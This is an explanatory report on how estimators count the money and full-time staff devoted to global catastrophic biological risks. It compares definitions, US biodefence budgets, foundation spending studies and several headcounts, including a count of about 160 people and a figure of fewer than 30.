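# How many people and how much money are aimed at catastrophic biological risks

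## What the estimates measure and why they are made

A global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) is the risk of a natural, accidental or deliberate biological event severe enough to threaten civilisation worldwide. Work against such events is a small part of biosecurity, which aims to prevent disease outbreaks of every kind or limit their harm. Several organisations have tried to estimate how much money and how many people are devoted to the worst cases. Among them are 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social impact; Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving; and Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their donations. The spending estimates range from tens of millions of dollars a year to more than a hundred billion, depending mostly on what the estimator counts.

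People trying to do the most good use these estimates to choose between problems, often between biological risks and the safety of artificial intelligence, based on where one more worker or dollar would make the most difference.

### Which disasters count

In 2017 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research centre, proposed a working definition of global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs) as events in which a biological agent could cause a disaster so sudden, extraordinary and widespread that governments and the private sector together could not control it. The agent may emerge naturally, be released deliberately, or be engineered in a laboratory and escape. Unchecked, the event would cause great suffering and death, and lasting damage to governments, economies, international relations and social stability. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*,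 a guide for donors, adopts this definition.

It gives no number of deaths. In 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), Gregory Lewis, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, uses the death of 10% of humanity, or about 780 million people at the time, as a rough indicator. That share is close to the worst toll of any recorded disaster. Lewis writes as a longtermist, someone who gives great moral weight to how humanity's whole future goes. The 10% line is his guess at the point where an event starts to endanger that future, and many terrible events fall below it.

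Lewis's example is antimicrobial resistance. In one modelled worst case, drugs stop working against common infections, 100 million people die over 35 years, and the world loses 2% to 3.5% of its output. Lewis thinks this scenario is too pessimistic, partly because it assumes that nobody develops new drugs in response. But his main point is that it would not be a GCBR even if it came true, because humanity survived for most of its history without antibiotics. By his standard, a billion dollars for new antibiotics counts as GCBR spending only where it also helps against something worse.

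*For the Good of the Globe*, a 2024 paper on the duties of states, starts from the Johns Hopkins definition and lists extreme drug resistance across several pathogens as a possible example. In *Assessing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2018), Crystal Watson, speaking for the Johns Hopkins centre, offered a shorthand with a much lower threshold than Lewis's: anything on the level of the 1918 influenza pandemic or above. That pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people. Watson also described an exercise in which former senior US officials faced the release of a fictitious engineered virus that killed more than 150 million people in about 18 months. Watson called that outcome catastrophic, although the death toll was only about a fifth of Lewis's threshold.

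Some authors define global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs) without numbers. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, refer to damage to civilisation severe enough to put its long-term survival in doubt, and an Open Philanthropy programme officer used a similar test in a talk at the conference EA Global (2018). *No Place to Hide?* uses a looser standard, describing scenarios with tens of millions of deaths or more. Two people counting spending on GCBRs can therefore include quite different programmes.

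### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

The reason to count at all comes from a framework that Open Philanthropy first devised and 80,000 Hours later put into numbers. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the value of extra effort into three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives. Written out, the product is:

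good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar, which is what the donor wanted to know. The same formula works with people in place of dollars.

The last factor, neglectedness, is the fraction by which one more dollar increases a problem's resources. If a problem receives R dollars a year, that fraction is 1/R. An extra $100,000 would enlarge a $10 million field by 1%, but a $1 billion field by only 0.01%. All the estimates in this subject are attempts to find R.

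Estimates of the scale and neglectedness of GCBRs have to use the same definition of the problem, which is easy to get wrong. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, by 80,000 Hours, reports results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked forecasters and subject experts about extreme events. The groups' median chances of a biological event killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100 were roughly 1% to 3%. For an engineered pathogen killing more than 1%, they were 4% to 10%. A lower threshold makes the problem more likely, but it also means that more existing pandemic spending counts as addressing it. Combining the risk under the wide definition with the spending under the narrow one makes the problem look more neglected than it is under either.

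### Why a small total is usually good news

The product is true by definition, so it cannot show that small fields are better places to work. That conclusion requires assuming that solvability stays about the same whether R is large or small. This means assuming logarithmic returns, where each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of two problems that receive $1 billion and $10 billion a year. Doubling the first costs $1 billion and doubling the second costs $10 billion, but both doublings produce the same proportional progress. If each doubling solves a share s, the share solved grows as s × log₂R, and one more dollar solves about 1.44 × s/R, so an extra dollar has a tenth of the effect on a problem that already receives ten times as much money.

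Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, explains why returns might take this shape. The explanation assumes that a field contains many separate problems, that their difficulty ranges smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones. People solve the easy ones first. About as many problems cost $1 million to $10 million as cost $10 million to $100 million, so each tenfold increase in spending yields about the same benefit. The result roughly holds even if nobody knows which problems are easy and everyone works on all of them at once. In one of Cotton-Barratt's toy models of this second case, with 100 problems, raising total investment from 200 units to 1,000 cuts the value of further work to about a quarter of what it was. Strictly logarithmic returns would cut it to a fifth.

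If returns are logarithmic, neglectedness tends to matter more than tractability when comparing problems. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses as its baseline a problem that would be 10% solved by doubling the resources spent on it. A problem ten times as tractable would be fully solved by one doubling, while one that is one-tenth as tractable would need about a thousand times its present resources to be 10% solved. Few problems under serious consideration fall outside that range. Spending varies far more. 80,000 Hours estimates that about $300 billion a year goes to global health and under $100 million to work against factory farming.

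The assumption can fail, and Cotton-Barratt expects it to do so mainly near the beginning or end of a field. The concern here is the beginning. A very small field may be unable to absorb money because it lacks organisations to hire people and managers to supervise them. In 2020 Lewis saw few openings for people who wanted to work directly on GCBRs, and named a shortage of operations and management staff as one constraint on growth. Early work can also make later work more productive. Lewis's example is research into whether technical or political remedies are more promising, which can guide later work. In both situations the hundredth person may achieve more than the tenth, and a tiny R no longer implies a high return. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase in fields of fewer than about 100 people, though it expects them to diminish across most broad areas.

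Annual totals also leave out spending from earlier years, which matters for some kinds of work. Bed nets against malaria wear out after about two years, so recent spending is the right thing to compare. But a vaccine has to be invented only once, so the relevant R is everything ever spent on the search. Biosecurity includes both work that has to be repeated and work that has to be done only once.

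### Three ways to count the same programme

An estimate can count explicitly targeted resources, meaning money or people whose stated main purpose is to reduce global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs). Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* fund is an example, since it exists to guard against catastrophic biological risks. An estimate can also count whole-field resources, meaning all the money and people in biosecurity, whatever kind of outbreak they are meant to address. Quality-adjusted spending falls between these two measures because the estimator starts with the whole field and discounts each part more heavily the less it helps against GCBRs.

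To illustrate the difference, suppose a government spends $100 million a year on a disease surveillance network. The network tests sewage and hospital patients for influenza, cholera and other circulating diseases, and it would also detect an engineered virus in the first weeks of its spread. Suppose also that each dollar spent on the network reduces GCBRs a tenth as much as a dollar spent on work designed to reduce them, and that the only other spender in the world is a $5 million institute devoted to GCBRs.

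| What is counted | Surveillance network | Institute | Total | Increase from an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly targeted | $0 | $5 million | $5 million | 20% |
| Quality-adjusted | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million | 6.7% |
| Whole-field | $100 million | $5 million | $105 million | 0.95% |

People can be counted the same way. Headcounts are usually given in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time for a year. An epidemiologist on the surveillance network counts as 0, 0.1 or 1 FTE, depending on the method.

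The explicit total suits a researcher who wants to know how many others already work specifically on GCBRs. The quality-adjusted total suits a donor who wants to know how much protection current spending provides, although the "tenth" it relies on is someone's judgement. The whole-field total suits a government official asking how much money might be redirected, or anyone considering expanding ordinary biosecurity in its present proportions.

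The explicit and adjusted totals should lead to roughly the same decision, provided that solvability changes along with the count. 80,000 Hours usually scores only direct effort, because indirect effort is hard to measure, and then corrects for indirect effort under solvability. In the invented case, suppose each doubling of *effective* effort solves 10% of the problem. Doubling the institute's budget raises effective effort only from $15 million to $20 million, which solves about 4%. Using the explicit count, an extra $1 million for the institute therefore solves 20% × 4%, or about 0.8% of the problem. Using the adjusted total, it solves 6.7% × 10%, or about 0.7%. The results differ slightly because the framework treats a curve as a straight line over a whole doubling. Combining the 20% from the explicit count with the 10% from the adjusted one would wrongly give 2%, more than twice the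 true value, and this error grows as indirect effort becomes larger relative to direct effort.

The choice of which spending to count can easily outweigh every other factor in a comparison between problems. On the 80,000 Hours scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, a field that receives $10 million a year scores 8 for neglectedness, one that receives $1 billion scores 4 and one that receives $100 billion scores 0. The organisation is reasonably confident that one problem is more pressing than another when their summed scores differ by four points or more. Switching from the narrowest count of GCBR money to the widest lowers the neglectedness score by about eight points.

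### How far ordinary biosecurity serves the purpose

Whether the explicit or the whole-field total is more misleading depends on how much ordinary biosecurity protects against the extreme cases. Lewis gives three reasons to think it does so a fair amount. First, most people who set budgets place some value on the long-term future, even if less than a longtermist would. Second, events that threaten civilisation would also kill vast numbers of people alive today, which is enough reason to guard against them. Third, many measures work against both large and small events. Surveillance detects outbreaks of either size, and efforts to stop the spread of biological weapons help prevent attacks of any size. Lewis considers this third reason the most important. He thinks the experts who disagree with him mostly do so about facts, since they agree that the collapse of civilisation would be terrible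 but think it very unlikely. That disagreement matters little where both sides would fund the same programme.

Even so, he thinks the money is poorly allocated for reducing GCBRs. In his view, the programmes broadly serve that aim, but people with other priorities chose them. Voters reward politicians for dealing with near and familiar threats. A state may regard its own destruction as about as bad as human extinction, and so have little reason to pay extra to prevent extinction. Protection against a global catastrophe also benefits other countries and people not yet born, none of whom pay for it.

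Lewis points to the Biological Weapons Convention, the main treaty against state weapons programmes. It had about three full-time staff and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's restaurant, and its members cut their 2018 meeting short by a day for lack of funds. Meanwhile, governments have run billion-dollar efforts to develop and stockpile vaccines against anthrax, which hardly ever passes from person to person.

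To compare value, Lewis draws on *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, in which Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) found that reducing the risk of extinction can be more cost-effective than reducing smaller biological risks. They estimated that a hypothetical $250 billion programme that lowered extinction risk by 1% of its present level would cost between $0.13 and $1,600 for each year of healthy life saved. Even the upper end compares well with extra health spending in rich countries. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 1% is an assumption rather than a measured effect and the calculation includes everyone who might ever be born. Lewis concedes that the result gets dramatically worse if one discounts future lives.

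Because biosecurity and work on GCBRs only partly overlap, he would rather steer the existing field towards GCBRs than add money to biosecurity as a whole, which he compares to buying a stock market index. He also prefers steering the field to building a separate line of work with little connection to it.

Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins centre, whom Lewis quotes, doubts that a lasting profession devoted only to GCBRs will form. The hospitals, vaccine makers and public health agencies that deal with ordinary epidemics would also have to deal with a catastrophic one. Inglesby would prefer to bring people who care about extreme events into the larger field. If that happens, a count of explicit GCBR work will miss a good deal of relevant work. But he also names activities that ordinary public health does not cover well, such as the weapons convention, codes of conduct for scientists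 and rules for research open to misuse. For those, a whole-field total is a very poor measure of how much is being done. Lewis accepts that if existing biosecurity were already closely aimed at GCBRs, the problem would look more like climate change or global health, which are huge but comparatively well funded.

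## How to estimate the money

Most estimates start with the United States government, which is the largest known spender and publishes its budgets. Foundations spend much less, but they include the few funders that name global catastrophic biological risks as their purpose. The next step is to discount each amount for its relevance to these risks. The date of each figure also needs checking, because old figures stay in use for years.

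### Start from government budgets

*Biosecurity*, an early review of the field by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is undated, but its interviews took place from July to October 2013. For government spending, it relies on Sell and Watson, two analysts at the UPMC Center for Health Security, the forerunner of the Johns Hopkins centre. Their *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (2013) put federal spending on civilian biodefence at $5.56 billion in fiscal year 2012, of which $478 million (8.6%) went to programmes solely for biodefence.

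The $478 million is not an estimate of money for GCBRs, because Sell and Watson's narrow category covers only deliberate attacks on civilians and their whole count leaves out money meant only for pandemic influenza. About $230 million of it paid for a Defense Department programme of cooperation with other countries on laboratory security and disease surveillance. Another $112 million paid for BioWatch, a system for detecting biological agents early. The Department of Health and Human Services accounted for 71% of all civilian biodefence spending that year but none of the narrow category, because its programmes also served other purposes, such as preparing hospitals for disasters in general.

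A single year's total can also be misleading, because it may include money meant for several years. In 2009 Project BioShield, which pays for medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs, received $2.2 billion to use over five years. Sell and Watson's figures for funding solely for biodefence therefore rise from $615 million in 2008 to $2.8 billion in 2009, then fall to $435 million in 2010. The programme spent the money on a different schedule.

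Definitions affect the total even more. For 2019, Lewis, writing for 80,000 Hours, counted $1.6 billion for biosecurity and $1.6 billion for pandemic preparedness, a total of $3.2 billion. Both came from a $14 billion health security budget that also covered nuclear and chemical threats and general readiness. Lewis thought some of the general readiness money probably also helped against biological threats. The figures appear to come from an annual series by Crystal Watson's team. That year's article, *Federal funding for health security in FY2019* by Watson et al. (2018), examined the president's request, so its 2019 figures are proposed amounts.

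In its newer profile, 80,000 Hours gives $17 billion for the same year, more than five times Lewis's count, and says the figure had grown to $27 billion by 2026. It refers readers to the *Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (2023), a visual guide to US biodefence budgets by the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank. 80,000 Hours calls both numbers "spending" but doesn't say whether the $27 billion is what the president requested or what Congress enacted.

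The White House budget office (OMB)'s *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) gives $12.1 billion enacted for 2022 and $11.3 billion requested for 2023. The 2023 request is less than half the council's figure of $24.3 billion for that year. OMB asked agencies to list every programme that served the national biodefence strategy. Where a programme also did other work, officials estimated the percentage of its money that went to biodefence. This method may explain part of the gap, as may OMB's omission of classified programmes.

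| Fiscal year | US total | Source | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $5.56 billion | Sell and Watson | Civilian biodefence, actual |
| 2019 | $3.2 billion | 80,000 Hours (Lewis) | Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, planned |
| 2019 | $17 billion | 80,000 Hours | Biodefence, estimated |
| 2022 | $12.1 billion | OMB | Biodefence, enacted |
| 2023 | $11.3 billion | OMB | Biodefence, requested |
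| 2023 | $24.3 billion | Council on Strategic Risks | Biodefence, estimated |
| 2026 | $27 billion | 80,000 Hours | Biodefence, requested or enacted not stated |

Very little of this money goes to stopping outbreaks before they start. OMB's table for 2023 lists $5.9 billion for preparedness and $264 million, or 2.3% of the total, for prevention. The report's text puts prevention at 6%. The text's other percentages roughly match the table if one excludes $2.9 billion that officials could not categorize, but prevention is still only 3% on that basis. In an older count, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found that 2% of more than $36 billion went to preventing other nations and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons, according to FAS's *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007*.

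Requests, enacted budgets and statements of need can differ severalfold, even for one agency. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) buys and stockpiles countermeasures for the US government. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* is for $3.3 billion, $355 million less than Congress enacted for 2026. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, puts the agency's own assessment of need at $13.7 billion in 2027 for its research and development arm alone, up from $1.8 billion in 2026. These figures come from ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), whose cover letter states that they do not replace the president's request. Treating the assessed need as a budget would overstate the agency's resources at least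 fourfold.

Enacted funding may also go unspent. The trade magazine Leader's Edge (2025) put the combined 2024 funding of the main federal biodefence organisations at over $20 billion, and reported that the Trump administration began cutting or eliminating many of their programmes in early 2025.

### Add up the foundations

Coefficient Giving's early review, in 2013, found only one foundation with a programme dedicated to biosecurity, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which spent about $1.5 million on it in 2011. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had spent about $44 million between 2000 and 2010, or about $4 million a year, and then left the field. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had also left. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist, told the reviewers that few private funders had stepped in after Sloan left.

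A researcher under contract to Open Philanthropy made a much fuller count in 2024. It took about 40 hours, including 34 for finding funders and estimating their budgets. The researcher combined about 20 search terms, such as "far-UVC" (ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air), "bioweapons" and "disease surveillance", with words like "grant" and "foundation", then read the first five to ten pages of Google results for each combination and noted every foundation that came up, over 100 in all.

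Each foundation's yearly biosecurity spending was then given a low and a high estimate, based mostly on annual reports published after 2020. Some ranges were wide, such as $3.4 million to $34 million for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, receives money from the Gates Foundation, so including both could count the same money twice. The low estimate excluded all of the possible overlap, and the high estimate excluded none of it.

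The totals were about $780 million and $1.6 billion, with a midpoint of $1.2 billion. Four funders accounted for more than four-fifths of the midpoint: the Wellcome Trust (about $370 million), the Gates Foundation ($330 million), CEPI ($180 million) and the Novo Nordisk Foundation ($110 million). Errors in the figures for small foundations barely change the total, but defining biosecurity differently for Wellcome or Gates could shift it by hundreds of millions of dollars.

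As a check, the researcher estimated all philanthropic spending on public health and assumed that 1% of it went to biosecurity, which gave an upper limit of $1.3 billion. The researcher averaged this with the low total of $780 million to get a best guess of about $1 billion, and was 70% confident that the true figure was between $500 million and $2 billion. The agreement between the two methods is weaker support than it seems, because the 1% assumption rested partly on a figure for US government spending that turned out to be wrong.

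The researcher mistook $88.2 billion for the US government's annual biosecurity budget. A reader pointed out that it was a five-year request, and OMB's report confirms this and shows that the president requested the money on top of the ordinary yearly budget. The researcher replaced the figure with the Council on Strategic Risks' $24.3 billion for 2023 and withdrew the conclusion that the United States made up about 90% of government biosecurity spending worldwide.

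The correction also undermines the study's best-known number, a world total of $130 billion a year. Up to $100 billion of that was government money, calculated by applying the same 1% to government health budgets. After the correction, the researcher called the $100 billion effectively an upper bound and thought the true figure might be half as much. The study also assumed that the United States accounted for about a third of government spending worldwide. If other governments were equally generous, the US figure of $24.3 billion would imply only about $73 billion from all governments, and the researcher believed most were less generous. 80,000 Hours still quotes the $130 billion without this qualification.

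### Separate out the money for GCBRs

To divide philanthropic spending by purpose, the researcher listed the main focus areas of each funder that gave more than about $1 million a year, and assumed that it split its money equally among them. The first version contained a mistake. A foundation with five focus areas entered each of them at its full weight, so its money counted five times. Angelina Li, a reader who checked the spreadsheet, found the error. In the corrected version, the largest areas are:

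| Area | Estimated philanthropic spending per year |
|---|---|
| Rapid vaccines | $309 million |
| Disease surveillance | $205 million |
| Research into how pathogens cause disease | $197 million |
| Treatments | $142 million |
| Antimicrobial resistance | $114 million |
| GCBR priority areas | $37.6 million |

The last row is 3.6% of a total of $1.04 billion. The equal split is a crude assumption, and the one outside comparison available suggests it can produce large errors. A separate source put philanthropic spending on antimicrobial resistance at $200 million to $230 million. The method used here gave about $140 million before correction and $114 million after, which is only about half the outside figure.

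The study's list of funders gives a slightly higher total for GCBRs than its table by area. It has Open Philanthropy at $30 million a year, the Dutch-based grantmaker Effective Giving at $10 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $1.7 million and Founders Pledge at $1 million, for a total of $42.7 million. The table's figure is lower because the researcher scaled the budgets down to fit the $1.04 billion best guess, which is less than the sum of the listed budgets. Each budget was expressed as a multiple of the smallest one used for comparison, the W. M. Keck Foundation's $1.67 million, but in the table each unit is worth only $1.47 million. Reducing $42.7 million in the same proportion gives $37.7 million, and rounding accounts for the remaining difference. Both figures describe the same grants, but $42.7 million is the better estimate of explicitly targeted money because it uses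 the funders' budgets as listed.

The estimate is still incomplete. All four funders are close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. In reply to a reader, the researcher guessed with low confidence that such funders provide more than 80% of philanthropic money specifically for GCBRs. If so, philanthropists would give at most about $53 million in total.

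Companies also pay for some relevant work. Many firms that make DNA to order check whether customers are asking for dangerous sequences, and the researcher thought these firms probably fund their industry consortium themselves. Governments may well contribute more than all the foundations combined, as the researcher suspected, but their budgets seldom label money as meant for catastrophic biological risks. The 2026 operating plan of ASPR (2026) has a line that comes close, which sets aside $10 million for countermeasures against "Disease X", a name for a future epidemic with an unknown cause. The same plan has about $1 billion for the national stockpile.

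### Adjust for relevance

In a quality-adjusted total, each part of the field has a weight between 0 and 1, with targeted work at 1:

adjusted total = (weight₁ × spending₁) + (weight₂ × spending₂) + …

In 2020 Lewis put the adjusted total at about $1 billion a year. 80,000 Hours calls this a "guesstimated" adjustment and gives it without the programmes or weights behind it. The current profile from 80,000 Hours repeats the figure in a note, adding only that most of the money comes from work that does not explicitly target GCBRs but is unusually useful against them. Nobody can check the $1 billion step by step, but dividing it by various totals shows the average weight it would imply:

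| Total spending | Average weight implied by $1 billion |
|---|---|
| $3.2 billion (US, 2019, Lewis's count) | 31% |
| $17 billion (US, 2019) | 5.9% |
| $27 billion (US, 2026) | 3.7% |
| $130 billion (world, 2024 study) | 0.8% |

This arithmetic is only illustrative, since it compares a guess from 2020 with totals for other years and, in three rows, for a single country. But it shows how differently two people could understand the same $1 billion. Someone with Lewis's narrow US count in mind might take it to mean that nearly a third of existing work serves the purpose, while someone thinking of the world total might take it to mean that almost none does.

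An explicit calculation would make such disagreements easier to find. For example, OMB's 2023 categories could be given illustrative weights of 50% for prevention, 20% each for surveillance and threat awareness, 10% for response, 5% each for preparedness and uncategorised money, and zero for recovery. The adjusted total would be about $860 million. Doubling the weight on prevention would add $132 million, while raising the weight on preparedness from 5% to 10% would add $293 million because that category is much larger. An estimator with limited time should therefore look most closely at the stockpiles, vaccines and hospital programmes that make up most of the budget, even though each dollar there may do little against the worst cases.

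The $42.7 million in explicit grants from the 2024 study would be only about 4% of Lewis's $1 billion, so they barely affect a total of this size.

Growth in the budget is also a poor guide to growth in the adjusted total. If the average weight had stayed the same while the US biodefence budget rose from $17 billion to $27 billion, the adjusted total would have risen from $1 billion to about $1.6 billion. But the new money could have gone mostly to programmes with little bearing on GCBRs, or mostly to the most relevant ones, and a single average weight cannot show which.

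### Bring the total up to date

The largest known change since 2024 is at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In its 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving expected to direct more than $100 million in biosecurity grants that year, over three times the $30 million a year in the 2024 study. The call sought projects to prevent engineered biological threats and improve the response to them. The biosecurity team said it wanted to "spend more and spend faster" because of advances in AI and biotechnology. AI might help malicious people obtain biological weapons, and biotechnology might produce new dangers even when people use it with good intentions. One example is mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life.

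These yearly figures should not be confused with cumulative ones. In February 2024, a reader of the philanthropy study counted $191 million in biosecurity grants across all years in Open Philanthropy's database. Using that total as R, the yearly resources in the neglectedness formula, would have overstated the funder's contribution more than sixfold. A yearly total can also be misleading, as BioShield's was, because a grant awarded in 2026 may pay for several years of work.

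Replacing Coefficient Giving's old $30 million with its $100 million target, and leaving the three smaller funders' figures unchanged, raises the explicit philanthropic total from $42.7 million to about $113 million. The new total is a minimum only if Coefficient Giving meets its target and the others have not cut back. A full count for 2026 would also need current figures for Founders Pledge, Sentinel Bio (a foundation devoted to biosecurity), and any giving by AI companies and their foundations.

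On these numbers, Coefficient Giving's share of the explicit total rises from 70% to 89%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on one organisation's plans, in a field that several foundations have already left. For other donors, the increase makes the area less neglected. An extra $1 million would have added 2.3% to the explicit total in the 2024 study, but it adds only 0.9% to a total of $113 million.

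## How to estimate the number of people

Governments publish biodefence budgets, but nobody publishes a staff list for work on GCBRs. An estimator has to build one, starting with a list of organisations that might employ such people and a rule for which of their staff count. Part-time work then has to become full-time equivalents (FTEs):

FTEs = people × share of working hours × share of the year

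Brown Pandemic Center's *Fellowship Announcement*, for example, offers places to at least five people in 2026, each working up to half time. Five fellows would add at most 2.5 FTEs, or fewer if their posts last less than a year.

The last step is to add people who work on these risks in governments, universities and companies that exist for other purposes. This is mostly guesswork, so the result should be a range. Suppose that dedicated organisations employ 150 people full time and that 200 people elsewhere do some relevant work. The total is 170 full-time equivalents if those 200 spend a tenth of their time on it, and 250 if they spend half.

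### Bakerlee's count of 160

Chris Bakerlee, who works on Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, produced the most quoted headcount in the first half of 2026. Bakerlee counted about 160 people worldwide who work full-time to reduce existential risk from biology, which Bakerlee in practice takes to mean the risk of everyone dying. Lewis's 10% threshold for a GCBR is much lower.

The count leaves out anyone for whom biosecurity is only part of the job, and anyone whose work helps somewhat but does not aim directly at the problem. It includes people at organisations focused squarely on existential biological risk, even if they care more about other benefits of their work. An accountant at such an organisation would apparently count as one person. A professor who spends four days a week on engineered pandemics and one day teaching would count as zero, though a full-time-equivalent count would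 give 0.8.

Bakerlee calls the count rough and does not give a range, the list of organisations, the number of staff at each, or the date of the count. It is unclear how the count treats short-term fellows, contractors and government staff doing secret work. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat it, and a different total next year could reflect either growth or a different rule about whom to include. Still, someone at the field's largest known funder is well placed to know the organisations it pays, so the count is most likely to miss people who have never needed its money.

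Other writers soon repeated the number without explaining the rule behind it. One appeal for new recruits said only that an estimated 160 people worked on the problem. Renaissance Philanthropy, which runs a biosecurity accelerator with support from Coefficient Giving, cites "one recent count" of fewer than 200 people working full time on catastrophic risks from engineered pathogens. It doesn't name the count, but this is probably Bakerlee's figure rounded up. The wording has also changed from existential risk to catastrophic risk, which should cover more people. There seems to have been only one count, though someone who read all these statements might think that several people had counted and agreed.

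Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the same team, gave an earlier figure in an 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, recorded on 12 August 2025. He said fewer than 100 people were working to prevent the worst biological scenarios. Taken at face value, the two figures imply growth of more than 60% in under a year. Some of that growth may be real, since the team was recruiting hard, but Snyder-Beattie gave a round upper limit and did not define who counted.

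### The figure of fewer than 30

Pivotal (2026), a fellowship provider best known for its AI safety programmes, gives a much smaller number. It announced a Frontier Biodefense Fellowship for at least 20 people and wrote, in support of it, that potentially fewer than 30 people work specifically on "defense-in-depth" (protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, detection of unknown pathogens, and rapid vaccines and drugs). Pivotal credited the 160 to Bakerlee but gave no source for the 30, and Bakerlee's published count has no such breakdown.

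The nearest thing to a breakdown is in Snyder-Beattie's interview with 80,000 Hours:

| Area | Full-time staff, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Protective equipment | about 3 |
| Supply of glycol vapours, which kill germs in the air | 0 |
| Improvised air filtration for buildings | 0 |
| Early detection | 10 to 12 |

These add up to between 13 and 15. Snyder-Beattie also mentioned a researcher who had spent a little time on medical countermeasures. A total under 30 in 2026 would be consistent with these numbers if there had been some hiring since, but that doesn't show where Pivotal's figure came from.

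The figure makes sense only as a count of people who focus on the worst cases, because vaccine development alone employs far more than 30. The zeros are also narrow, since Snyder-Beattie meant that nobody worked full time on how to obtain and distribute glycols in an emergency, and said that some people were looking at this part time. By October 2025, the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity was inviting research proposals on glycol vapours (Tessa and Anemone, 2025, *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025*).

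### Check the count against lists of organisations

A new count could well start with Biosecurity World, a public map of the field. It classifies organisations by type and activity, and its makers record their inclusion decisions so that others can challenge them. At launch it had about 120 organisations and a filter for those focused on GCBRs, according to *Announcing Biosecurity World*. Bakerlee's 160 people would average only 1.3 per organisation if spread over all 120, so most of the organisations must fall outside Bakerlee's count or contribute hardly anyone to it. The filter is therefore much more useful for a count than the total number of organisations.

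The October 2025 issue of Tessa and Anemone's newsletter has a shorter list, with news from 17 organisations that the editors believe do useful work against GCBRs. That would mean about nine people per organisation, which is plausible. The biology programme at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, was looking for a vice president to supervise a team of nine, which would bring it to ten people.

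Adding the other groups with known numbers gives a partial total:

- NTI's biology programme: 10
- early detection, mainly the Nucleic Acid Observatory at the non-profit SecureBio: 10 to 12
- the protective equipment project: about 3
- work to prevent mirror bacteria, by Bakerlee's estimate: about 10

This comes to 33 to 35 people, or about a fifth of the 160. The figures date from different months, and the mirror bacteria group may include staff of several organisations. The other 125 or so would have to work elsewhere. Of the remaining organisations in the newsletter, at least four have much wider purposes, including the vaccine funder CEPI and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. That leaves ten, which would need an average of 12 or 13 people each to account for all 125. But the October issue has no entry for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security or for any AI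 company, so some of the 125 could easily work at places like those.

A total in the low hundreds therefore looks reasonable, though this check is too loose to distinguish 120 from 250. Including or excluding even one borderline organisation can change the total noticeably. NTI's programme, for example, works on pandemic preparedness and the governance of biotechnology as well as on GCBRs, and its ten people equal 6% of Bakerlee's total.

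A proper count would add up the people listed on the staff pages of every organisation on the filtered map, all on the same date, and remove duplicates. One of Pivotal's mentors, for example, is listed at both Oxford and SecureBio. The count would need repeating often because staff numbers change. The Nucleic Acid Observatory received a large grant to expand soon after Snyder-Beattie's interview, and *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026* (2026) reports that the research group Active Site was looking for a chief of staff and expected to advertise at least four other roles. A single issue of the newsletter is not enough for a count, because *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) covers only eight organisations and refers readers to the June issue for four more.

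### Check the count against the money

Dividing roughly $40 million a year of explicitly targeted philanthropy by 160 people gives $250,000 per person. That could plausibly cover a professional's salary and benefits, plus a share of office space, equipment and travel. If the result had been $25,000 or $2.5 million, one of the two estimates would probably be badly wrong.

The match is partly luck, because the money comes from a 2024 study and the headcount from 2026. With the updated philanthropic total of about $113 million, the average rises to around $700,000 per person. At $250,000 each, that money would pay for about 450 people. The headcount could be too low, but some grants also cover several years of work, and some pay part-time researchers whom Bakerlee's rule excludes. Equipment can also cost a great deal without employing many people, and one very large purchase would make the average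 meaningless. For example, Snyder-Beattie described a possible stockpile of 30 million reusable masks for essential workers, which would cost $150 million to $300 million.

The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction, because governments, universities and companies may pay some of the 160 people. If they paid 40 of them, the original $40 million would support only 120 people, at about $333,000 each.

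### Who is missing and who counts twice

A count based on public information will miss some of the relevant people, and nobody knows how many. Intelligence and defence staff can't always describe their work, and researchers outside government may withhold details that could help an attacker. Bakerlee used to urge great caution about sharing such details but now thinks the field took secrecy too far.

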